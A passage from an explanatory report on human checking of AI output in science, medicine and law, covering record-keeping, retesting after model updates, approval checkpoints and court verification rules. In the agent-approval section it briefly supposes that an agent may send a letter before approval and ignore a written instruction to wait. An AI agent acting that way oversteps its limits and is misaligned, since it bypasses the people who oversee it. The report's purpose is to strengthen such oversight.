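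The run date matters because providers can change a model without changing its name. In Litvak's study, the two commercial review tools did not report a version, so the run date was the only clue to which version had produced a review.

Advice differs on how detailed the records should be. Sharpton and colleagues consider it impractical and unnecessary for scientists to log every interaction, but want them to be able to state which models they used, for what purpose, how they verified the output and what human judgment they applied. The lawyer in 정's article recommends fuller records, including who approved the final use and why, because a company in a dispute has to prove that it checked. Both positions make sense in their own fields. A firm might keep full records for anything that leaves the office and a short note for internal drafts.

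A model update can make earlier test results out of date. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance for American hospitals from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, recommends that vendors tell hospitals about changes that might call for an extra performance check. A team can keep a fixed set of tasks with known answers and run it again after every update.

For example, a team might have 300 such tasks on which the old version made about three errors, a rate of 1%. If the rate hasn't changed, the new version will make seven or more errors only about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 3%, it will do so about 80% of the time. Seven errors would therefore be a reasonable signal to stop and investigate. A small office with 20 test tasks will notice only a large change in the error rate.

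The team should repeat the planted-error test too, because a new model may make different mistakes. Reviewers who were good at spotting invented cases may be worse at spotting real cases that are described falsely. Retesting is already common in software and hospital monitoring, but the size of the test here is based on statistics, not on trials of AI review.

### Approval before an agent acts

An agent can act on a wrong statement before anyone reads it. If it drafts a letter with the wrong notice period, the lawyer can fix the draft, but may not be able to undo the harm once the agent has sent it. A person should therefore approve any action that is irreversible or hard to reverse before the agent takes it.

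The lawyer in 정's article puts these checkpoints where an error would cause a loss, such as when sending something outside the company, issuing an official document, settling legal rights, handling personal or confidential data, changing access permissions or spending money. Involving a person in every task would slow the procedure and could train people to click "approve" without looking, as automation bias would predict.

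Reviewers at these points need the authority to reject or stop the action. The lawyer warns that an approval button without a real check can make a company's negligence more obvious, because there is a record that someone had the chance to look. The procedure should state what the reviewer must check and against which source.

For the notice letter, the approver should see the exact letter, the recipient and clause 9, not only the agent's summary. If the agent changes anything after approval, it should have to ask again. The software should also block the agent from sending the letter without approval, because the model may not follow a written instruction to wait. These recommendations are based on how agents work, and none of the trials described here tested them.

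### How published frameworks compare

Published frameworks agree that people must check important output, but they use different tests to decide how much checking is enough.

| Framework | What determines the amount of checking | Strictest treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life science, Sharpton and colleagues | Whether anyone can verify the output, the researcher's expertise, and the cost of an error | An outside expert must check what the researcher can't judge | Reasoning and research practice |
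| Intensive care, Devanand and colleagues | Possible harm, reversibility, and the need for independent clinical judgment | No routine use | A literature review and agreement among six experts |
| Hospitals, Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | How close the tool is to decisions about patients | More frequent monitoring | Existing frameworks, meetings and a survey of hospitals |

Sharpton and colleagues base the decision to check on the reviewer's expertise as well as the consequences of an error. A biologist may be able to check a paper's claim about bacteria but not its choice of statistical test. They also list warning signs that call for an immediate check whatever the stakes, such as an unfamiliar citation in the researcher's own field or a result that fits the hypothesis perfectly.

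Devanand and colleagues add that a clinician who gets an implausible or potentially harmful output should stop using the model for that task, document the incident and report it. They consider reversibility separately from harm, as the procedure here does. They call their framework a basis for future research rather than a guideline ready for practice. Their literature search ended in January 2025, so it doesn't cover current models.

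Hospitals need checks beyond those done by individual users because one tool may affect thousands of patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals report AI-related incidents confidentially to an independent organization so that others can learn from them. According to 24x7, the Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals.

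Court rules mostly require the same amount of checking whatever the stakes. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that a federal appeals court in Denver now requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can punish a violation by striking the document, dismissing the appeal or imposing a financial penalty. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges adopted a similar requirement that also covers evidence produced by AI.

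Courts differ on who must check a filing. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires verification by a person responsible for the document. A federal judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025) requires a signature from everyone who helped draft the filing, whether or not they used AI. This makes it harder for a drafter and a signer to each assume that the other has checked, but several people can still sign without any of them having opened the source.

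The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines on verification, on supervising lawyers, on overseeing vendors and automated systems, and on agents and other systems with authority to act. A law firm could divide the steps described here in the same way, making the drafter responsible for checking claims and managers responsible for giving reviewers enough time.

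Neither the life-science decision guide nor the intensive-care one includes a step for measuring how many errors the reviewer catches. Without that measurement, an organization can follow every other step and still not know whether its review works. Little research addresses this gap. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, which found that fewer than 3% examined governance questions such as responsibility or whether users' trust matched the model's reliability.
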